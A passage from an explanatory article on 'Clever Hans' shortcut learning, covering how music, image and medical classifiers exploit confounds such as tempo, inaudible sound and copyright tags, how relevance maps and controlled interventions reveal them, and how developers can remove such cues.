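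Duplicate recordings could explain only a small part of the score. *The "Horse" Inside* used all 698 excerpts, but *Deep Learning-Based Automatic Downbeat Tracking* (2019) notes that Sturm had found 13 duplicates among them. A random split in the same proportions would put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set for about five of these pairs, so duplicates might account for about five of the 190 correct answers.

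### The decisive step and a cheaper investigation

Sturm describes the decisive step, time stretching, as an intervention in a causal model because it separates tempo from the rhythmic patterns that accompany it in the original recordings.

Sturm, Kereliuk and Pikrakis (2014), in *A closer look at deep learning neural networks*, had already used time stretching on such a network and traced its score to the confounding of tempo with label. Someone who only needs to know whether the score demonstrates rhythm recognition could stop at about that point. A cheaper investigation would have three parts:

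1. Train a classifier on tempo alone, to find out how many labels a system could match without using rhythm.
2. Read the description of the input features, to find out which cues the system cannot receive.
3. Change the speed of every test recording by the same few amounts, fixed in advance, and report the accuracy at each speed. Do the same with pitch as a control.

This version needs no search, and it would skip the stressed bursts, the 6,020 random rhythms and the analysis of the network's weights. The plain noise bursts are worth keeping for anyone who wants to know what the network uses instead of rhythm. They need only 200 synthetic recordings, and they revealed the halving and doubling, which stretching real music had not revealed.

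An experimenter could also measure how much the patterns contribute by setting all 206 test recordings to the same tempo and counting how many the network still labels correctly. Repeating this at several tempos would show whether the result depended on the tempo chosen. A score near chance at every tempo would mean the network gets little from the patterns by themselves. A higher score would mean it uses something besides tempo, though this could be an unknown cue rather than the rhythm of the dance.

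## Finding cues nobody suspected

Before he ran his experiments, Sturm suspected that the ballroom network relied on tempo, because competition rules tie each dance to a narrow range of speeds. Researchers often have no such lead, but they can still look for the cue by taking the system apart to find out which inputs its score depends on, or by using software that maps which parts of an image or recording contributed most to an answer.

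### Taking a genre classifier apart

In 2014 Joakim Andén and Stéphane Mallat reported accuracies of up to 91% on GTZAN, among the best at the time. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, set out to explain these scores. They began by tracing what each number the classifier receives says about the sound. The features come from a technique called the scattering transform, which in its simplest form has three steps:

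1. Split the recording into 85 overlapping frequency bands.
2. Measure the average strength of each band about 2.7 times a second, which gives 80 snapshots of a 30-second excerpt.
3. Take the logarithm of each measurement.

More elaborate versions add further layers that describe how quickly the strength of each band rises and falls. With two layers, a snapshot has 747 numbers instead of 85. A classifier labels each snapshot, and the recording gets the most common label.

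Twelve of the 85 numbers described bands centred below 20 hertz, which people cannot hear. So the system could be using inaudible sound, but the tracing did not show whether it was. The original classifier combined all the numbers in 45 comparisons between pairs of genres, so nobody could easily tell which numbers mattered.

The researchers replaced it with decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each about a single number, such as whether one band is stronger than a threshold. They trained a separate tree on each of the 85 numbers, using two partitions of GTZAN. One was random, and the other was the corrected partition, which leaves out repeated excerpts and keeps each artist on one side of the split. The results for the two partitions differed most noticeably in the bands close to or below the limit of hearing.

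They then trained a tree on the 12 inaudible bands alone. Its normalised accuracy was 60.4% on the random partition, about as good as the original 2002 result on GTZAN, but only 22.5% on the corrected partition, compared with 10% for guessing. Most of the useful information in these bands therefore seems to have helped the tree recognise particular artists or recordings.

The trees showed that inaudible sound is a confound in GTZAN, but not that the original classifiers used it as a cue. To test whether they did, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues filtered the test recordings, but not the training recordings, to weaken everything below 20 hertz by at least 30 decibels. They checked that they could not hear the difference.

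| Features | Random partition | After filtering | Corrected partition | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, one layer | 79.2% | 31.6% | 55.0% | 22.4% |
| Scattering, two layers | 88.0% | 50.8% | 66.5% | 44.5% |
| Scattering, three layers | 83.6% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 53.2% |
| Conventional spectral features | 78.0% | 39.2% | 53.3% | 30.1% |

The features in the last row do not use the scattering transform, so the problem lies partly in the dataset. Other systems that receive very low frequencies may have the same problem.

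Filtering and repartitioning also affected different genres. With one-layer features, results for classical music improved on the corrected partition but worsened after filtering, while those for country did the opposite. An artist filter alone would therefore not have controlled for the inaudible sound.

This is an unusually clear case of an irrelevant cue, because people cannot hear the sound and so cannot use it to decide that a song is disco. Tempo in rumba is more debatable, since it may be part of what defines a rumba. Sturm had listened to the whole dataset, but he could not have found the inaudible cue that way.

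The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Because the features are logarithms, filtering shifts the 12 numbers well below their values in the training data rather than setting them to zero. A classifier may fail on such unfamiliar inputs even if it made little use of those bands before. Results on the corrected partition suggest that this happened. A tree using only the inaudible bands scored just 12 points above chance there, yet filtering them out lowered the one-layer system's score by about 33 points. The bands may be more informative in combination with others, but part of the loss probably comes from how unfamiliar the filtered recordings are.

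Retraining the system on filtered recordings would help separate the two effects, because it would then have seen the low values in training. In the doctoral thesis *A Critical Look at the Music Classification Experiment Pipeline*, Rodríguez-Algarra (2020) added systems trained this way and still concluded that the scattering-based systems use information at inaudible frequencies.

Medical recordings can contain similar cues. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), which examines datasets of patients' speech, cites a study that used only the silent parts of recordings to classify whether people had Alzheimer's disease, with nearly 100% accuracy. The background noise or the recording equipment presumably differed between the two groups.

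### Mapping what contributed to an answer

Dissection worked on the genre classifier because each feature had a known meaning. Many image classifiers receive raw pixels and learn their own features, which have no known meanings. Researchers instead use a *relevance map*, which scores each pixel's contribution to one answer and displays the scores as colours over the image.

One widely used method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's output and works backwards. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

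Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 7.5 back to the first and 2.5 to the second. Each unit passes on all its relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the output that the map is meant to explain.

Sensitivity analysis, by contrast, measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A pixel can matter a great deal to the present answer even if changing it slightly would make no difference, so the two kinds of map can differ.

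### The photographer's tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used relevance maps to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network already trained on a much larger collection. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the textures and edges in different areas of a picture.

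The network had an average precision of 72% over the 20 categories, compared with 60% for the older classifier. But on horses they were almost equal, at 81.6% and 80.5%. Anyone reading these scores would have thought that both could recognise a horse.

The network's relevance map mostly highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's mostly highlighted a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this kind of tag, because they came from the same online collection of horse photographs. Researchers had used the dataset for years without reporting the tags.

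Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a picture of a horse. The older classifier no longer labelled the picture "horse", while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier labelled it "horse". Among the test pictures, the older classifier also detected far more of the tagged horses than the untagged ones.

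Besides relying on the tag, the classifier recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture. It labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

### Grouping many maps

A researcher who looks at a few maps can easily miss a cue that only some pictures contain. Four out of five horse pictures had no tag, so their maps could not have revealed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps for a whole category into groups:

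1. Calculate a relevance map for every picture in the category.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 squares.
3. Link each map to the ones most similar to it.
4. Estimate how many separate groups the links form.
5. Have a person look at examples from each group and decide what they have in common.

The fourth step uses some standard mathematics. Let W be a table of the strength of the link between every pair of maps, and let D be a table with each map's total link strength on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix

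L = D − W

has as many eigenvalues equal to zero as there are completely separate groups. Take four maps that form two linked pairs, with links of strength 1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, they become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second still indicates two groups. Real data rarely has perfectly separate groups, so researchers look for such a jump.

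The method found four groups among the older classifier's horse maps. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another it lay on hurdles and other features of riding events. In the remaining two, it lay on tags, with one group for upright pictures and the other for wide ones. The classifier was therefore using both relevant and irrelevant information. These strategies did not appear when the researchers grouped the photographs instead of the maps.

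The method's most impressive discovery concerned the neural network, which had done so well on horses, recognising them mainly from the animals themselves. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the extra space in other pictures by repeating the pixels at the border. On photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky. One group of maps showed that the network recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding, and changing how the space was filled strongly affected its answers. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this.

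Grouping works less well when the cue is subtle or exceptions to it are rare. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tried to use SpRAy to identify which images contained a confound. They report that it worked poorly with complex features and with datasets in which very few images broke the link between the confound and the label. Training favours using the confound most strongly on those datasets. They also note that pixel maps are hard to interpret when cues overlap, as an image's colour and background texture do. Grouping the scores from a deeper layer of the network can help, but people cannot read those scores as pictures.

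### Models trained without labels

The classifiers discussed so far learned to match labels. Developers now often start with a *foundation model*, which someone else has trained on a very large collection of data without labels for any specific task. The model converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the developers train a small classifier on these numbers. If the representation emphasises an irrelevant cue, every classifier built on it may inherit the problem.

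Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such cues in unsupervised models (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024). There was no label to explain, so they explained why a model treated two images as similar. They did this by dividing the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

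In one experiment they built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, using combined chest X-rays from two sources. One source had only patients without COVID-19, and the other, a collection on GitHub, had patients with and without it. The detector's normalised accuracy was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the GitHub images alone, where it misclassified 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as having it. It made no mistakes on images from the other source.

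The maps suggested that printed text was the reason. When PubMedCLIP treated two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar, much of the similarity came from text printed on both images. This evidence is not conclusive. The test set had only 25 GitHub images without COVID-19, so the 40% amounts to about ten patients, and the two sources could also differ in ways other than text. Whatever the cause, the uneven results make the detector unfit for diagnosis.

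A second experiment tested the effect of text directly. CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP was developed, had treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, so that it no longer helped to distinguish them:

| Model | Original pictures | With a logo on every picture |
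|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Only CLIP's accuracy fell much. When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, the drop almost disappeared (85.2% versus 85.0%). This is good evidence that the logo affected CLIP through the model's sensitivity to text, not merely by covering part of the picture.

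SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness, responding mainly to the people holding the fish in photographs. On a test balanced across the kinds of fish, with people in every picture, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins's from 83.1% to 75.6%.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences more to the training methods than to the data. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and text in a picture often helps with that. The other two learned to recognise when two altered crops came from the same picture, and a person in the middle is usually enough to do that. More data of the same kind would not necessarily remove either cue.

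They also examined a simple detector of factory defects. It learned from pictures of faultless products and flagged any new picture that differed too much from them. Maps of the pixels showed that most of the relevance was on the defects, but some was on the background. A map that also separated coarse from fine detail traced the background relevance to the finest detail, which had nothing to do with the defects.

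The researchers then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smoothed away some of that detail. The share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. A factory that upgraded its software in this way would have made its inspections much worse.

Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show that Clever Hans effects are widespread in models trained without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported this for defect detectors and similar systems, finding at least some cases in every model it examined.

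### When a map highlights the wrong thing

A relevance map is easy to over-interpret. A bright area on a copyright tag may not mean that the system has learned to use the tag. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this inference by training models for which they knew whether it was correct.

Researchers took 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained neural networks on each version.

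The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. The researchers measured how often a network rated a random dog picture as more likely to be a dog than a random cat picture. For these networks, the figure was 92% when the test pictures had watermarks in the same pattern as the training data, but 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the second version scored about 89% on both tests.

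If relevance maps reveal what a network has learned, the watermark should be much brighter in the maps for the first group of networks. Clark and colleagues compared the average relevance of the watermarked area with that of the whole picture, using five popular methods. The ratio was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, whatever the network had learned. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while its usefulness as a cue in training explained at most 3%. The watermark's relevance was highest for the networks trained without watermarks.

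The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detecting filter with no trained model. When the researchers reversed the brightness scale, so that larger numbers meant darker pixels, the watermark's relevance went from unusually high to unusually low for some methods, even though the pictures and the networks' accuracy were essentially unchanged. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous something is in the picture.

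Their result weakens the original argument from the horse maps, since they used a similar watermark and the same settings for layer-wise relevance propagation as Lapuschkin and colleagues. The discovery still stands, because removing the tag made the classifier miss the horse and adding it to a picture of a car made the classifier label the car a horse. Neither result depends on the map being right. The map led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the tag, but it might also have highlighted the tag for a classifier that ignored it.

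The maps from all five methods did give the watermark slightly more relevance on average when it had been a useful cue. The difference was reliable over thousands of pictures but much too small to detect in a single picture. The watermark was also an imperfect cue, since a fifth of the dog pictures lacked it and a fifth of the cat pictures had it.

Maps may do better when the cue predicts the label perfectly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained to distinguish cars from cats after every car picture had received a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner. The network was 98% accurate on pictures with the square and 63% on those without it. On the marked pictures, the brightest point of a sensitivity map fell on the square 96% of the time. Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarser maps from a deeper layer, found it every time. On clean pictures,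 Grad-CAM still pointed to the empty corner 92% of the time, but the sensitivity map did so only 56%. A researcher who had only clean pictures and the sensitivity map could therefore have missed a cue the network relied on heavily.

Before researchers trust a mapping tool, they can test it by planting a cue similar to the one they suspect, training one system with the cue and another without it, and checking that the maps differ. A bright spot that appears for both systems is weak evidence of what either one relies on.

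Even a reliable map can't confirm a cue, because it shows which area of the picture matters but not which property of that area. To identify the property, an experimenter has to change only the suspected one and compare the effect with an equally large change elsewhere in the picture. Removing something can also confuse a system by making the picture look unnatural, so a useful second test is to add the cue to pictures from another category.

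### Brain scans

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) combined maps with changes to the data. The study used 990 brain scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, and kept all scans of the same person in one part of the data split. Researchers often use software to remove the skull and other tissue around the brain from such scans, a step called skull-stripping. Tinauer and colleagues suspected that the outline left by skull-stripping might serve as a cue.

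They trained networks on whole and stripped scans. They also converted the scans to pure black and white, which kept the shapes but removed the differences in brightness between grey and white matter.

| Version of the scans | Whole | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

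Stripping the skull from the scans raised accuracy by about 10 points, and removing the shades of grey from the stripped scans lowered it slightly or not at all. The relevance maps for the stripped scans were brightest around the outline of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks were using contours that the software had introduced.

The black-and-white scans are stronger evidence than the maps. Clark and colleagues found that maps tend to highlight sharp edges whatever a network has learned, and skull-stripping leaves a sharp edge between the brain and the empty background. The accuracies on the black-and-white scans show that shape is enough to reach the same score, but a network trained on the original stripped scans could still be using something else.

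The shape may be relevant, however. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues chose their thresholds to preserve signs of this. A network could therefore be using the outline to detect a symptom of the disease rather than an artefact of how the software trims a patient's scan. A network also scored 78.0% on black-and-white scans that had not been stripped, so the software's outline cannot be the only informative shape. An experimenter could strip the same test scans with several programs, or move the cut slightly while leaving the brain tissue intact, and see whether the diagnoses change.

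## Deciding whether the cue matters, and removing it

Once an experimenter knows which cue a system uses, someone has to decide whether that cue is acceptable. According to Sturm, this depends entirely on the use case, and a horse is useful as it stands if it meets the user's requirements despite relying on a confound. In 2015 Sturm added that finding a horse is worthwhile even when it doesn't meet them, because knowing the cue helps researchers improve both the test and the system.

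### When a horse is good enough

Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon, in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions* (2019), describe a cue that is acceptable for one purpose but not for another. Most artists work in only a few genres, so a system that recognises artists can attach genre tags to a fixed set of recordings. A record label that wants to tag a back catalogue by nine blues musicians can use such a system even if it has only learned their nine voices. Researchers who want to know whether the system has captured what defines blues must treat the same cue as irrelevant, and so must the label once it signs a tenth musician.

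Users can sometimes predict whether a horse will do without running it. Take the flamenco system that responds to a hum on the tapes. If a share f of the flamenco tapes and a share o of the fado tapes have the hum, its normalised accuracy is

(f + 1 − o) / 2

In the radio archive, all the flamenco and a fifth of the fado had the hum, so a system that uses the hum to identify flamenco scores (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90%. If the archive repairs the wiring, new recordings of both kinds will lack the hum, and the system will score 50% on them. Whether the cue matters therefore depends on how much of each kind has the hum, which a user can measure in the recordings the system will have to handle.

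Those numbers can change, especially if somebody benefits from changing them, and a fraudster has a reason to add silence to fake speech. Nobody has a similar motive to add a hum to fado recordings.

### Does tempo define a ballroom dance?

People who disagree about whether a system is a horse often agree on which cue it uses but not on whether that cue is relevant. In the case of the ballroom network, one view is that tempo is relevant because competition rules tie each dance to particular tempos, and dancers cannot perform the same steps at every speed. On this view, a system that responds to tempo is using part of what defines a cha cha.

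Sturm gives four answers:

1. Researchers treat tempo and rhythm as separate properties. Dixon and colleagues designed their rhythmic patterns to ignore tempo, and André Holzapfel and Yannis Stylianou later compared rhythms by a method that allows for differences in speed.
2. The rules say which music is eligible for a competition, not which music deserves the name of a dance. Several recordings in BALLROOM break them.
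3. The original task was to learn rhythmic patterns, so accepting tempo changes the task after the fact.
4. A tempo detector is of little value to someone who wants to find or compose music with the rhythms of these dances.

The third answer is the weakest, because the early papers also described the task as classifying dances. The fourth is the strongest, because it would hold whatever the dataset's creators had intended. Another reply is that even if tempo is relevant, a dance classifier should do better than this network. The tempo ranges for cha cha and tango overlap in the official rules, so a system needs something besides tempo to choose between them, yet a slight increase in speed was enough to make the network label cha chas as tangos.

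The two sides have since come close to agreeing. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues, including Sturm and Dixon, write that tempo may be a legitimate cue for identifying a dance style, because the music's speed limits which moves dancers can make, but not for identifying rhythmic patterns. The network can therefore be a partial solution to identifying dance styles even if it is a horse for identifying rhythmic patterns.

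### Cues that people ignore

A more general objection is that a pattern is no less real because people fail to notice it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Their experiment worked roughly as follows:

1. Take a photograph of a dog and alter it very slightly, so that a trained network labels it "cat". To a person it still shows a dog.
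2. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat". Do the same for the rest of the training data, with various pairs of labels.
3. Train a new network on these photographs, nearly all of which look mislabelled to a person.
4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new network did much better than chance. It could not have learned the correct labels from the visible animals, so the slight alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples partly because they use patterns that predict the label but are easy to disrupt.

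This is a strong reply to anyone who dismisses a cue only because people don't use it. Suppose a network detects a disease from a faint pattern in X-rays that no radiologist can see. If the disease causes the pattern, the pattern is relevant to diagnosis. What people can perceive matters more when people decide what the label means. Listeners are the authority on whether a song contains singing, though not on whether a patient has a tumour, so Gouyon and colleagues could reasonably require that their filters leave a listener's answer unchanged.

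But a pattern can also predict the label without being relevant. The ordinary photographs in step 4 came from the same dataset as the others, so they could share any quirk in how someone collected the cat pictures. The inaudible sound in GTZAN also predicts the labels of recordings that a system was not trained on. To show that a pattern comes from the cats themselves, a researcher would have to find it in pictures from many unrelated sources or explain how cats produce it.

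People take shortcuts too, so holding software to a higher standard may seem unfair. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, notes that students with partial knowledge often guess by picking the odd one out. In its example, the choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Without seeing the question, one person might choose the can because it is the only drink. Another might reason that the other three do not degrade, guess that the question is about recycling, and choose the can.

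Both get the right answer without reading the question, but only the second has shown any knowledge of the subject. The toolkit therefore counts a question as flawed only if language models can answer it from the choices alone and the question they infer does not match the real one. Students also guess successfully, but educators regard that as a fault in the test, so it is a reason to write better questions rather than to trust the score.

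A listener who identifies a song as reggae by recognising Bob Marley can usually also identify reggae by an unknown band, whereas a classifier trained on GTZAN may have learned only to recognise Marley. Researchers know a great deal about what else people can do, but they cannot assume that a program has the same abilities. Sturm compares this assumption to believing that a stereo must be a capable musician because it plays music.

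### Would more data solve the problem?

In the 2014 discussion that followed Sturm's message about horses, Thibault Langlois argued that the problem lay mostly with the datasets. If the genre dataset from the 2004 ISMIR contest had been so large and difficult that the best system reached an F-score of only 35%, he wrote, perhaps nobody would be talking about horses. He suggested training on an extremely large collection and using the contest dataset only for testing, so that a good score would make it "less likely that the system is a horse". Langlois was proposing both more data and a different source of data for testing, and each proposal needs its own answer.

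*¿El Caballo Viejo?* reports that slight changes of tempo still greatly altered the network's score, even though its Latin-music dataset is 4.5 times larger than BALLROOM. More recordings and an apparently weaker confound did not remove the network's dependence on exact timing.

The study of singing that Langlois himself wrote with Gouyon and colleagues used three datasets of different sizes. The last column gives the range of average F-scores for the "no vocals" label across their three methods:

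| Dataset | Recordings | Without singing | F-score for "no vocals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL500 | 502 | 58 | 0.45–0.57 |
| MSD24k | 1,677 | 531 | 0.66–0.80 |
| MagTag5k | 2,349 | 723 | 0.66–0.76 |

Systems did better on the two larger datasets, which also had a higher proportion of recordings without singing. But slight filtering could make systems do no better than guessing on all three datasets. Because that result came from a search for errors, it is only weak evidence that dataset size did not help. The systems had probably learned a confound, but the researchers did not know which one. They gave loudness as a hypothetical example. If every song with singing were loud and every other recording quiet, a loudness meter would get a perfect score.

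Neither study tried the second proposal, because both trained and tested on parts of the same dataset. Testing on separate data can expose a problem. Gouyon and colleagues cite *Three Current Issues in Music Autotagging* (Marques, Domingues, Langlois and colleagues, 2011) as showing that leading systems trained on one dataset typically fail on datasets from other sources. Marques and colleagues also found that small changes to the set of tags or the choice of recordings could alter results dramatically.

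But a system can fail on separate data for different reasons. It may have relied on a confound, or the new recordings may differ in ways that would cause even a good system to make errors. Success can also be misleading if the separate data shares the confound. Classifiers trained on BALLROOM scored almost as well on thousands of later excerpts from the same website, but those excerpts probably had the same tempo confound.

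More data helps most when the confound is an accident of a small sample. All the blues in GTZAN comes from nine artists, and a collection with 900 blues artists would make it much harder for a system to match the label by recognising voices. More data helps least when the confound comes from how people make or collect the music. If musicians play cha cha at about 124 beats per minute because dancers expect it, a larger collection will still link that tempo to the label. Sturm argued in 2016 that improving data, figures of merit and statistical tests treats only the symptoms, and that the field should adopt the formal design of experiments. This means planning which factors to vary and which to hold fixed, so that researchers can tell their effects apart.

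### Measuring two confounds at once

The 2019 study by Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues does this for GTZAN. An ordinary artist filter narrows the training data as well as the test data, which makes a lower score hard to interpret. The researchers therefore give the same trained system several tests that differ in which cues they make available:

1. List the suspected confounds. For GTZAN they chose repeated artists and inaudible sound.
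2. Choose an intervention for each. To control for artists, select which recordings go into the test. To control for inaudible sound, filter the recordings.
3. Draw a training set and build a test set for every combination of interventions. Two confounds need four test sets: ordinary, without familiar artists, without inaudible sound, and without either.
4. Train many kinds of system on the training set, and score each one on all four tests.
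5. Repeat with new training sets, and compare the scores.

Step 3 is difficult when a genre has few artists. For each genre, the researchers draw at random 100 times from 100 excerpts, putting each one back before the next draw. The drawn excerpts form the training set, with some appearing several times. The excerpts that are never drawn, about 37 of them, form the ordinary test set. Removing every excerpt by an artist in the training set leaves a test set with only new artists.

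If fewer than ten excerpts remain, the procedure sets aside all the excerpts by randomly chosen artists until it has at least ten. It then draws the training set from the other artists. In simulations, the initial random draw left too few excerpts by artists outside the training set, making this extra step necessary, in 0.11% of draws for disco and 99.99% for blues.

Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues drew 40 training sets and combined 12 kinds of features with 8 learning methods, which made 3,840 systems. The filter reduced sound below 19 hertz to a millionth of its power. The two interventions had similar effects on average:

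| Removed from the test | Average fall in normalised accuracy | Genre with the largest relative fall | Genre with the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar artists | 8.5 points | Blues (53%) | Metal (8%) |
| Inaudible sound | 9.8 points | Jazz (37%) | Hip hop (6%) |

The averages hide different patterns. For artists, a straight line describes the relationship between the two scores fairly well:

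score without familiar artists ≈ 0.712 × ordinary score + 0.034

A system with an ordinary score of 60% would fall to about 46%, and one with 30% would fall to about 25%. A system that guessed at random would stay at about 10%. Systems thus kept roughly 71% of their advantage over chance. The best systems deviated from the line, so it is only a rough guide for them.

The smaller test set did not cause the fall in scores. When the researchers shrank the ordinary test set at random to the same size, 54% of the scores were at least as high as before, compared with only 13% when they removed artists who also appeared in the training set. But the remaining excerpts may still have been harder. An artist with a single excerpt can never be in both sets, so the filtered test set contains a disproportionate number of artists who appear rarely, and they may be less typical of their genre.

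Inaudible sound affected some systems much more than others. Those with scattering features, which describe some frequencies below 20 hertz, lost between 41% and 57% of their score on average. Systems with other kinds of features lost no more than 4%. Among genres, scores fell least for hip hop and most for jazz, which has no obvious reason to contain such sound. This counters the objection that very low sound might be a legitimate part of some music, such as the deep bass drums of hip hop.

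The researchers also filtered the systems' training recordings. Scores on these fell by 28 points on average, so the systems had often used inaudible sound, or something related such as overall energy, to recognise them. The researchers did not retrain any systems on filtered music, so some of these losses may have occurred because the filtered recordings were unfamiliar.

The fourth test set shows whether the two confounds overlap. Suppose a system scores 60% on the ordinary test, 50% without familiar artists and 40% without inaudible sound, so the separate falls are 10 and 20 points. If the two confounds gave the system unrelated information, removing both should lower the score by about 30 points. If the score falls by only 22, some of the information was available from either confound. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues found this kind of overlap for the scattering features. A likely reason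 is that recordings by the same artist often share the studio and equipment that produced the inaudible sound.

They also compared how each test ranked the systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Removing familiar artists barely changed the order (0.91, or about 95% of pairs of systems in the same order). Removing inaudible sound changed it much more (0.52, or about 76% of pairs), and removing both changed it slightly more than that (0.45). In one group, the second-worst learning method became the best once the inaudible sound was gone. A shared flaw can therefore distort comparisons between systems, contrary to what some researchers say. Inaudible sound changed the order of these systems considerably, while familiar artists left it nearly intact but widened the gaps between them.

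The researchers left the learning methods at their default settings, and one kind of neural network hardly beat guessing, so the numbers may not apply to carefully tuned systems. A more important limit is that the method measures only confounds that somebody already suspects, though it makes testing for those much easier for later researchers. SoundSoftware, a code repository, hosts the programs and an updated index of GTZAN, in which only 23 of the 1,000 excerpts are still unidentified.

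### Ways to remove a cue

If relying on the cue is unacceptable for the intended use, the developers have to change the data, the training or the input, and then retrain the system. Which change is best depends on why the cue is correlated with the label.

Cleaning the data is the simplest remedy when only some items cause the problem. The corrected partition of GTZAN, for example, drops 70 excerpts and keeps each artist within one subset. Cleaning cannot fix BALLROOM, because a researcher would have to delete recordings until every dance had the same range of tempos. The official ranges for waltz (84 to 90) and quickstep (200 to 208) do not overlap, so hardly any recordings would remain.

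Developers can instead balance the cue, so that it is about equally common under every label. The archive could record flamenco in a quiet studio, or add the hum to some of its fado recordings. Perfect balance may not be necessary. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examined language models trained with rewards to decide when to use software tools. Some learned to choose a tool based on a superficial cue in the request, but this largely stopped when the link between cue and task was weaker than about 80%.

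That threshold does not apply to every system. The networks that Clark and colleagues trained on cats and dogs learned to use a watermark that appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. The imbalance a system tolerates presumably depends on how easy the cue is to detect and how hard the real task is.

The remedy should also target the cue's link to the label rather than the cue's quality. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), researchers laid artificial textures over small photographs so that the texture predicted the label. Weakening this link reduced or delayed the networks' reliance on texture more effectively than degrading the pictures while the texture still predicted the label. A faint hum heard only in flamenco recordings may therefore be a more harmful cue than a loud hum unrelated to genre.

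Developers can weaken the link without new recordings by varying the cue during training. Qin and Lerch made their genre network ignore tuning by adding copies of the music with slightly shifted pitch. For ballroom music, Sturm suggests training on many copies at different speeds, but the range of speeds has to be wide enough. If developers changed the tempo of every recording by up to 10% either way, cha cha would cover about 108 to 141 beats per minute and rumba about 90 to 119. The ranges would overlap, but a tempo of 135 would still indicate cha cha rather than rumba. To break the link completely, developers would have to choose each new tempo without regard to the dance.

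Sturm also suggests removing the cue from the input by giving all recordings the same tempo. Setting waltzes and quicksteps to about 132 beats per minute would mean speeding up the slowest waltzes by more than half and slowing the fastest quicksteps by more than a third. The software that changes the tempo leaves traces in the sound, and every slow waltz would have traces of being sped up. A network could then learn to recognise these traces instead of the tempo. For the same reason, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues warn that applying the same fixed change to both training and test data may fail to break the link between the cue and the label.

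Removing a cue works better when it occupies a separate part of the input. For example, a developer can leave out the scattering features below 20 hertz without losing anything a listener hears. Few cues are this easy to isolate. When Kauffmann and colleagues smoothed away fine detail in factory photographs, for example, their detector missed far more defects.

A last option is to change what training rewards. In *Spurious Tool Use*, the researchers also rewarded agents for using a tool only when they needed it, as judged by another language model. The agents stopped relying on the superficial cue and did not get worse at their tasks. The paper acknowledges that the judge may have its own biases, so developers would have to test it as well.

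### When one cue replaces another

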